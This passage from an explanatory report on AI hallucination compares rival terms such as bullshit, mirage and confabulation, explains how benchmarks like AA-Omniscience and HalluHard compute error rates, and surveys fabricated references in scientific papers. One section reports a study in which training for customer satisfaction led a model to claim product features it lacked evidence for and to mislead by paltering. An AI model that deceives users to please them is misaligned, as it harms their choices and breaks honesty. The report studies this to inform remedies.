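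When its information showed that the feature was absent, Llama 3 8B claimed that it was present in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the training, more than 80% of replies received the top rating for satisfaction. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly weakened the link between the model's estimates and its claims, rather than confusing it about the products.

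This is close to what Frankfurt had in mind, since the trained assistant pleased customers with little regard for the facts. But it counts against the argument from design. If every language model were equally indifferent to truth, training could not have made these models more indifferent. The result supports the view of Kalai and colleagues that rewards have a large effect on false statements, and it suggests changing those rewards as a remedy. Misleading language also increased when Liang and colleagues prompted several larger models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's.

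They also looked for four forms of bullshit in the replies: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. An assistant palters if it praises a fund's past returns and leaves out the high risks. After the training, paltering harmed customers' choices more than any other form. Most names for false statements don't cover paltering, because nothing in such a reply is false. "Falsification" is an exception, since it includes omitting results.

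The measurements have weaknesses. The probability of one token only roughly indicates what information a model holds, and an inaccurate estimate would make the model look more indifferent than it is. The index is also undefined for a model that asserts every statement, because a correlation cannot be calculated when one variable never changes. People rarely agreed on which replies contained each form of bullshit, with scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rise in false claims about products is much firmer evidence, because the researchers knew what information the assistant had.

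Liang and colleagues adopt the term "bullshit", whose central feature is indifference to truth, but they think indifference describes some hallucinations better than others. If a model's internal estimate is wrong and its claim follows that estimate, they call the result an honest mistake.

### Mirage, delusion and undesirable output

Anna Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin in California, and Nate Angell prefer "mirage". In a mirage, layers of warm and cool air bend light so that a patch of sky looks like water on a road. A camera would record the same image, so a traveller who takes it for water has made an error of judgement, not of sight. Similarly, a chatbot produces text that looks like knowledge, and the reader decides whether to treat it as knowledge. According to The Tech Humanist Show's *The Mirage of AI Hallucinations* (2025), Mills and Angell want a metaphor that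 encourages critical thinking instead of making the technology seem almost sentient.

The word has clear advantages in a classroom. It does not name a symptom of illness, and everyone knows to test a mirage by going to look. But it can put too much of the error in the reader's mind. An invented paper does not exist whether or not a student believes in it, and a company could use the metaphor to blame the student for being fooled. Angell himself uses "mirage" as a verb for what the machine does. He told the podcast AI lab by information labs that people need a way to discuss "when an AI mirages", so that they do not treat all its output alike. He disagrees here with Pearson and with Hicks and colleagues, whose broad definitions group all the output together.

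A 2026 Stanford paper uses "mirage" in another sense, for models that describe images they never received. As Envisioning's *mirage effect* explains, the researchers removed the images from six sets of visual questions, and leading models still scored 70–80%, sometimes describing X-rays that were not there. This sense refers to a failure in the model, whereas Mills and Angell chose the word to draw attention to the person looking.

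LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* also lists "delusion" as an alternative name. In psychiatry, a delusion is a false belief held firmly despite evidence against it. The word might suit a wrong answer that a model repeats however the question is worded, but it attributes a belief to the model more directly than "hallucination" does. It also fits badly when a chatbot replaces one false reference with another as soon as the user objects.

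Bender and Inie's "undesirable output" avoids any comparison with a mind, but people can dislike output for many reasons. Pantsar and Fabry, who also suggest "undesired" as a plain description, say that developers want chatbots to avoid bad grammar and offensive text as well as factual mistakes, and "undesirable" covers all three. Some false statements are also welcome to the reader, as when a sycophantic model agrees with a user's mistake. Because the term does not specify what is wrong with the output, it does not suggest a remedy. "Factually incorrect", another of Pantsar and Fabry's suggestions, also avoids psychological language and is much clearer.

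### The case against all mental metaphors

In a preprint from September 2024, Pantsar and Fabry argue for ending the search for a better comparison with the mind. They rely on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor helps people understand one subject by matching parts of it to a more familiar one. For example, someone who says "I'm a little rusty today" is describing the mind as a machine.

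Such a metaphor can fail in three ways. The two subjects may be too different, as in "snakes are just big worms", which leaves out that a snake can kill. There may be no workable way to match their parts, as Pantsar and Fabry complain about "mathematics is poetry". Or the supposedly familiar subject may be unclear. "Life is hell" explains little, because religions describe hell very differently and most people understand life better than they understand hell.

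Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" fails in three ways. Researchers define it differently, chatbots have no conscious perceptions, and producing language is a kind of action, so it shouldn't be compared with perception. "Confabulation" also has many definitions. Narrowing it to false memories of one's own past makes it clearer, but a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. People also confabulate to make sense of their own lives, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do anything similar. They reject "bullshit" because a chatbot has no agenda or intentions.

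They consider two objections. The first is that these are only words, so a poor metaphor does no harm. They reply that some users may take the words literally and come to think a chatbot has beliefs or even feelings, which could be dangerous if those users rely on it for emotional advice. The second is that the metaphors use everyday meanings, so disagreements among scientists do not matter. They reply that everyday meanings vary as well.

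Their standard for similarity seems too strict. A metaphor needs to match only in the respect that matters. "I'm a little rusty" is clear even though minds do not rust and differ from machines at least as much as chatbots differ from people. For "confabulation", the respect that matters might be filling a gap with plausible detail, which a program can do without a personal past. De Boer and colleagues defend their comparisons on this basis, saying that the observable behaviour is similar but the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

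Another reply is that a technical term can be useful apart from its original meaning. Farquhar and colleagues agree that researchers should use metaphors carefully, but they think "hallucination" spread because it names an important phenomenon. Their definition of "confabulation" requires no knowledge of psychiatry, since it depends only on whether answers are wrong and vary arbitrarily. But if the definition doesn't use the medical meaning, a plain label such as "inconsistent error" would do just as well and be harder to misunderstand.

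Some defenders also expect the comparison with illness to lead to better technology. De Boer and colleagues describe a form of therapy in which patients learn to ask whether an experience makes sense and whether other people share it. They compare this to having a model re-examine its own answer and having several models check one another. These methods are reasonable, but de Boer and colleagues do not show that inventing them required psychiatry. Farquhar and colleagues describe their detector as grounded in statistics.

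Pantsar and Fabry ask what a metaphor adds that a word such as "wrong" does not. "Hallucination" gives researchers a convenient name for a class of errors, and they have not agreed on a better one. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", but keep "hallucination" as the general term. Teachers and students have less need for a general name. "This paper does not exist" and "this paper does not support the claim" are more informative than any of the proposed words, and people can use either sentence without taking a view on what happens inside the model.

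| Name | Usual meaning | What it captures | What it wrongly suggests | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Perceiving something that is not there | Output with no basis in fact | The model has senses | Better input |
| Confabulation | A false memory that fills a gap | Plausible detail in place of missing knowledge | The model has a faulty memory and believes the result | Outside knowledge and human oversight |
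| Bullshit | Speech without regard for truth | Fluency that does not depend on accuracy | All output is equally unreliable | Different rewards in training, and distrust by readers |
| Mirage | An optical effect that people misread | The reader's part in the error | The output itself is not at fault | Scepticism and checking |
| Delusion | A firm false belief | Errors that persist | The model has beliefs | None in particular |
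| Undesirable output | Any result that people do not want | The fact that someone judges the output | Falsehood is a matter of preference | None in particular |
| Fabrication | Making up data or results | Sources that do not exist | An intent to deceive | Searching for the source |
| Falsification | Changing or omitting results | Real sources that the output misreports | Deliberate tampering | Reading the source |

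## How often models answer wrongly when they do not know

The meaning of a hallucination rate depends on what testers divide the number of false outputs by. They may use the number of questions asked, answers received, separate claims in those answers, or questions the model failed to answer correctly. On one current test, the same answers from one model give a rate of about 12% or about 57%, depending on the denominator.

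### How testers measure factual error

That test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine tests used in its overall ranking. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities.

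A program writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or drops any that are ambiguous or depend on a particular document. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several right answers, so the program narrowed it to ask about a 2020 decision by a named court. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation. The team also tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. The scores therefore describe questions that only an expert would be likely to answer, and models should make fewer errors on most of a student's questions.

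Short answers make grading simpler. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Another language model grades the replies. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed best with those of human graders. The choice of grader affects the scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its overall ranking in August, scores rose slightly although the tested models had not changed.

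Testers must also decide how to treat abstentions. Most tests reward guessing, but the AA-Omniscience prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that a similar instruction sharply reduced confident errors, so an error rate measured with such an instruction may not apply to a chat without one.

AA-Omniscience is meant to measure what a model can recall, so it does not allow web search. Its makers argue that recall matters even when a model can search. In an example from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a model asked about "MCP" needs to recognize the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, before it can search for the right thing.

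A Google benchmark scores the same models with and without search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6% of questions correctly from memory and 73.2% with search. GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4% and 83.8%. These are separate parts of the benchmark, so the differences only roughly show what search adds. Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy was 68.8%. Some of the remaining 31.2% may have been abstentions rather than errors, so Hacks/Hackers may overstate the error rate when it concludes that the model gets facts wrong about a third of the time.

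### What the denominator changes

AA-Omniscience has two main measures besides accuracy. If c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions, then:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it does not answer correctly. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0.

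In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. On its "Max" setting, the model answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. It did not give a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions, which makes its hallucination rate, the share of those questions it answered wrongly, about 57%. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

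Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A news article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), gives the rate as 4.2% and adds that no other model with at least 45% accuracy had a lower one. Carbon's accuracy must therefore be at least 45%. Its net score can be no higher than 64, the third-highest on the board, which belonged to another setting of Fable. With a hallucination rate of 4.2%, that limits its accuracy to about 65%. It therefore answered between 1.5% and 2.3% of all questions wrongly.

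| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 79% | 45–65% (derived) |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | About 12% (derived) | About 1.5–2.3% (derived) |
| Partly correct or abstained | About 9% (derived) | About 33–53% (derived) |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | About 13% (derived) | About 2–5% (derived) |
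| Hallucination rate | About 57% (derived) | 4% |
| Net score | 67 | 43–64 (derived) |

Voss writes that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which misreads the measure. The 4.2% is a share of the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly, so Carbon is wrong on a smaller share of the whole test than Voss implies. Voss also misses Carbon's main weakness, which is that it gave no fully correct answer to between a third and just over half of the questions. By the same reading, Fable "hallucinates 57% of the time", although it answered nearly four in five questions correctly. Voss probably makes the same mistake in writing that Grok 4.2 hallucinates on roughly 22% of complex questions, since that figure also comes from AA-Omniscience data.

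A model with very little knowledge can still have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the board, 8%, but it is tiny by current standards and presumably cannot recall many specialist facts. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. That score would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

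The net score corrects for this, but it depends on a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer does. It takes away one point for each wrong answer, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues pair with a confidence threshold of 50%. If the penalty were nine points, Fable would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 and Carbon would score between 24 and 52, though Fable might abstain more often if the questions stated that penalty. A student who checks every answer would do better with Fable, because a wrong answer does them little harm, while a student who never checks would be safer with Carbon but would have to find many answers elsewhere.

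### Results since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, led by Claude Opus 4.1 with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but guessed more often, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the first half of 2026, had a similar profile but higher accuracy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

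| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (November 2025) | 36% | 31% (derived) | 48% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (first half of 2026) | 57% | 37% (derived) | 86% | 20 (derived) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 79% | 12% (derived) | 57% (derived) | 67 |

Accuracy more than doubled between Opus 4.1, the first model to lead this board, and Fable, the latest, and the share of wrong answers fell by more than half. The hallucination rate rose, however, meaning that when Fable does not have the right answer, it is slightly more likely than Opus 4.1 was to give a wrong one. Better recall has done more to reduce errors among the leading models than better abstention has.

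In October 2026, version 1.1 of the question set removed "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to separate the models, and this lowered most models' scores. The table therefore probably understates the gain in accuracy and net score. The change should have affected the hallucination rate less, because that rate depends very little on questions that nearly every model answers correctly.

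Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original questions, so developers could also have raised their models' scores by training on them. It has checked for this by comparing results on the public and private questions. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so models in general show no sign of having learned the published answers.

### Long answers with citations

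AA-Omniscience tests short answers from memory, but students often want an explanation with sources and then ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of conversation. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two replies, another language model writes a natural follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

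Outside programming, a grading system picks five claims from each reply and checks each one in two steps. It first looks for the cited source, which can expose fabrication. It then reads the full text, including PDFs, to see whether the source supports the claim, which can expose falsification. A claim that fails either step counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In one example, a reply correctly cites the paper on SimpleQA but says that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

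For programming questions, the system checks for software packages or functions that do not exist, and counts the whole reply as hallucinated if it finds one. The average across the four subjects therefore combines the share of claims that are hallucinated with the share of replies that are hallucinated.

Without search, the average rate was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. With search, it fell to 30.2% and 38.2%. On research questions, which are closest to a student's request for studies of school start times, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately:

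| Model, on research questions | Wrong or missing source | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references. It did much less to make claims match their sources, especially for GPT-5.2, where about half of the claims were still unsupported. This is good evidence that search prevents fabrication better than it prevents falsification. Fan and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers, which may explain why Claude did better.

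Search did not help in every subject. With it, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. These increases are small and may be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect search to help in all subjects.

HalluHard is best understood as a measure of whether a reader could confirm a claim by following its citation. A true claim fails if the model attaches it to the wrong paper, so a rate of 84% on research questions does not mean that 84% of the claims were false. Maynez and colleagues could likewise count a true addition to a summary as a hallucination. HalluHard's measure is useful to students who have to cite sources, because a true statement with the wrong source is a bad citation.

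The grading system is also imperfect. Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims by hand, which took them about ten hours. The system matched their agreed verdicts 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. The system could therefore be wrong about many individual claims, but not often enough to explain a fall from 84% to 30%.

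Fan and colleagues found that in the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first reply reappeared. The model receives the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, each time it replies. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, apparently because follow-up questions narrow the task to one function or bug.

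Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.2, but more reasoning did not always help more. On legal questions its rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Longer reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more citations, and each additional claim can be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used 350 short questions, some about obscure facts and others about things that do not exist. Models abstained more often when asked about an invented artwork or paper than when asked about a real but little-known one. Fan and colleagues think that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training data, which make a guess worthwhile, while an invented item leaves none. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding that a familiar name can stop a model from refusing to answer.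 A teacher who tests a chatbot with a made-up title may therefore get an "I don't know" and overestimate how well it handles a real but obscure study.

HalluHard's published results cover models up to late 2025. Newer and larger models usually had lower rates. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 58.8% without reasoning or search, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5. Current models probably have lower rates still, though the AA-Omniscience results suggest that the improvement may be uneven.

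### Summaries of a supplied text

Rates are much lower when the model only needs to summarize a text it has been given. Vectara, a company that sells AI software to businesses, publishes a leaderboard for this task. A program compares each summary with its source, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain something the source does not support. In the July 2026 results that Voss quotes, the rate was 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a model from the French company Mistral and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

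If thirty students each asked GPT-5.4 for one summary like those in the test, about two would get a summary with an unsupported statement. Most students would therefore never see an error, but a class would regularly encounter one. The measure also misses omissions. A summary of the school start times paper that reports the extra sleep but leaves out the unchanged marks would pass, because everything in it is in the source.

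Newer models do not always do better when working from a text they have been given. Gemini 2.5 Flash is older than GPT-5.4 but has less than half its hallucination rate. A model that does well at this task can still often answer wrongly from memory. Jackson and colleagues single out a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash for its high hallucination rate on questions of that kind.

Models do much worse on other tests of the same skill. On the part of Google's benchmark where models must answer from a supplied document, the three models named above scored between 62% and 70%. The two tests differ in their documents, tasks and grading, and a developer could truthfully quote either result.

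Vectara also had to replace the documents in its summaries test as models improved, because so many models had clustered at the top that the leaderboard no longer separated them. SimpleQA has the same problem when models can search. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search reaches 95.1% on it, while about 3% of its questions or answers are thought to be faulty. Testers respond to such scores by writing harder questions. Headline error rates can therefore stay high for years while models improve, and rates from old and new tests cannot be compared directly.

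### Easy questions asked more than once

A single answer to each question does not show whether a model would give the same answer another time. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of consistency, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It contains 544 prompts that most people would find easy, grouped into "families" of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

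Each of 18 models answered every prompt several times. On a single attempt, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Each of the five also solved every family of related tasks at least once over several tries, so none of the tasks was beyond them. The strict score gives credit for a family only if the model succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. On that score, the five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

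Small error rates add up quickly when every answer has to be right. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 92% of the time, and twenty in a row only about 67%. A student who relies on a chatbot for a whole assignment is closer to the second case.

*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It also says that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. This is another mistake about the denominator. One in thirteen is the share of families in which the model was not fully consistent, while the best models got only 2% to 4% of individual answers wrong.

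The exam is weak evidence about factual errors because 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting mugs, which the narrower definitions do not count as hallucinations. Kelly and colleagues also kept an opening prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so the results exaggerate how often models fail easy tasks in general. The exam does show that a model can have an ability and not use it every time, so one right answer is poor evidence that the next person to ask will also get one.

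Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found inconsistencies in chatbots' answers about public affairs. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

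Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses were subtler. Some chatbots gave outdated information as if it were current, or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as applying everywhere. In a few cases a model was clearly inconsistent, and one stopped giving a coherent answer.

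Full Fact's work used only 22 questions, so it is better evidence of the kinds of error people meet than of how common they are. Few of these errors look like an invented reference. For example, a rule may be correct for England but wrong for Scotland. A student could easily repeat such an answer, because most of it is correct and a quick search may turn up a page that agrees with it.

Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found almost no change in the net score, so they now run it once. Individual answers may still vary between runs, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average over thousands of questions. If a model gets a hundred questions wrong in one run and a different hundred wrong in the next, its score is the same both times.

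### One model on several tests

GPT-5's results on different tests show how much the figures can differ for a single model, though some are for GPT-5 with extra reasoning.

| Test | What GPT-5 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Write long answers on well-documented topics, without search | About 1% of claims hallucinated |
| SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions, with search | At most 4.9% of answers wrong (derived) |
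| AA-Omniscience, November 2025 | Answer hard specialist questions, without search | About 49% of all questions wrong (derived); hallucination rate 81% |
| HalluHard | Give cited answers over three turns, without search | 64.8% hallucinated, averaged over four subjects |

None of these figures is more correct than the others. Whether someone quotes 81% or 1% for GPT-5 may depend on whether they want to criticize it or sell it. The figures differ mainly because of how well documented the subject is, whether the model can search, and how much detail and sourcing the answer needs.

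Models are hard to rank because the same ones do not do well on every test. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 with reasoning beat Claude Opus 4.5 without search but lost to it with search. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a more extreme case. In November 2025 it had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 26%, because it usually abstained when it lacked the answer, though it got only 16% of the questions right. On HalluHard, which calls for detailed answers with citations, its average rate was 79.5%, the third-worst of 17 results. Haiku's caution on short questions would have given little protection to someone who asked it for an explanation with sources.

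## False references in scientific, student and legal writing

False references are the easiest false statements to count, because an index of publications will usually show whether a cited work exists. With most other claims, someone has to pick the claim out of a long text and find evidence about it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, therefore call science "the most measurable instance" of a problem that probably affects all knowledge work.

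A reference can fail in three ways. The work may not exist, a real work may appear with wrong details, or a real work may not support the sentence that cites it. The student could get an invented paper on school start times, the real paper with the wrong authors, or the real paper wrongly cited as evidence that marks went up. Programs can now check very large numbers of papers for the first two failures. Finding the third usually takes a reader who knows the subject, and most studies of references leave it out.

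### Early tests of ChatGPT

Researchers began counting false references within months of ChatGPT's release. For *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT suggest 50 medical research topics and write a proposal on each. Five researchers looked up all 178 references in the proposals and found a valid DOI for 109. Another 41 were real works with a wrong DOI, and the researchers could not trace the remaining 28.

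That makes 16% of the references fabricated. Other accounts of the study give different figures, partly because its abstract is easy to misread as adding the 28 to the 69. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* gives 17% for journal articles alone, and possibly as much as 23% with book chapters and websites included.

*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) found a much higher rate. In April 2023 the team had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers and give each reference's PMID, its number in the PubMed index. Of the 115 references, 54 (47%) did not exist, 53 (46%) were real but had at least one wrong detail, and eight (7%) were correct. The PMID was wrong in 93% of them, and the team thought accuracy might have been better if they had not asked for PMIDs.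 They checked only bibliographic details such as authors, year and page numbers, so some later accounts are wrong to say that the 46% misreported what real papers found.

In another exchange, from March 2023, ChatGPT produced 35 citations, and two were real. Twelve resembled actual papers but had errors such as the wrong authors or year, and the other 21 combined pieces of several papers. Emsley's untraceable references are from the same year. *Fabrication and errors* pools six early studies, including Athaluri's and Bhattacharyya's, and finds that 51% of 732 citations were fabricated. Much of chatbots' reputation for inventing sources comes from these tests, which used models that are now more than three years old.

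### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models give more accurate references, but not accurate enough to copy unchecked. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026. A program searched four indexes for each title the models gave, and a person reviewed every possible match.

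Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find, and only 14.9% were correct in every detail. Those averages include some small and old models. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that the team could not find, and 31.8% were correct in every detail.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct, among those | Correct in every detail, of all responses |
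|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Sonnet 4.5 named real papers about as often as Opus 4.6 but usually got the authors wrong. Typically the first author was right and the co-authors were invented. A student who searches for the title will find the paper and may never notice that some of the names are wrong.

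Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with about 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Opus 4.8's overall rate was low because it declined so often, and a student who pressed it for a reference might be more likely to get a fabricated one than with Sonnet 4.5.

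Topaz and colleagues also tested whether models repeat false references that are already in print. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference they removed was a known fabrication. The models almost never reproduced it. The titles they generated had an average similarity of 0.34 to the printed ones, where 1 means identical, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. A blacklist of known false references would therefore catch few new ones. These passages may have made the task harder, though, because there may be no real paper that fits some of the gaps.

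How often a model invents references also depends on the subject. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on three mental disorders, and 35 of its 176 references did not exist. The share was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, both of which researchers have studied less. School start times are also a fairly narrow subject, so the student should expect more invented references than someone writing about depression.

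Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, examined 36 documents from four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. They found more invalid references when citation requirements were stricter, as Naboulsi's results would suggest. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims. A teacher who stops requiring sources may therefore see fewer fake references without a drop in total errors.

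*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports accuracy for whole replies as well as for single references. Five graders put 350 queries about orthopaedic guidelines to ChatGPT-5 and received 2,736 references. Of these, 7.13% were fabricated, far below the 47% that Bhattacharyya and colleagues found, and 49.34% were correct in every detail. But all the references were right in just 28 of the 350 replies.

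### References from chatbots with search

Fan and colleagues found that search removed most of the bad references on research questions. But *GhostCite* (2026), which tested 13 models, found that online search had no consistent effect. The rates of invalid citations in that study ranged from 14% to 95%.

A model with access to search may not always copy its references from the results. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten such systems cited. When an address failed, they checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, for a copy showing that it had once worked. A failed address with no archived copy had probably never existed. By this test, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented, depending on the system. Four OpenAI models had no dead links with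 archived copies, which suggests that they made up the addresses that failed.

Rao and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, but the archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved would count as invented. They also report that "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invented 10.7% of addresses, against 4.8% for ordinary models with search. Most of that difference comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%.

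Simple software can prevent many false references. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1% (from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1). A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same program but kept proposing links that had already failed.

Specialist search tools for academic work don't let the model write the reference at all. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes one method. The model puts only a code number after a claim, and a program checks that the number belongs to a document it retrieved, then fills in the stored title and authors. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, later tested 100 references from such tools and concluded that the tools almost never invent references, though they inherit small errors from their databases and still cite real papers for claims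 those papers do not support. The student who needs a real study of school start times would be better off with one of these tools than with a general chatbot, but would still have to read the study.

### False references in published papers

Zhao and colleagues measured how many false references reach the scientific literature. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review, and in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. Some references have always been untraceable because of misprints or obscure sources, so the team counted only the rise above the level before ChatGPT.

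By August 2025 this excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 false references for 2025 across the four collections, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. They cannot identify which references are false with this method, and they attribute the whole rise to language models. That assumption is reasonable, because on arXiv the rate was higher in papers whose abstracts showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

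In most affected papers, only a small share of the references were false. The senior authors had usually published less than those of comparable papers. The false references tended to credit prominent people. When the team could match a name to a real researcher, that researcher had on average 69% more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references. This is consistent with how Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved when it credited the well-known Karpathy with a real paper he did not write but declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher.

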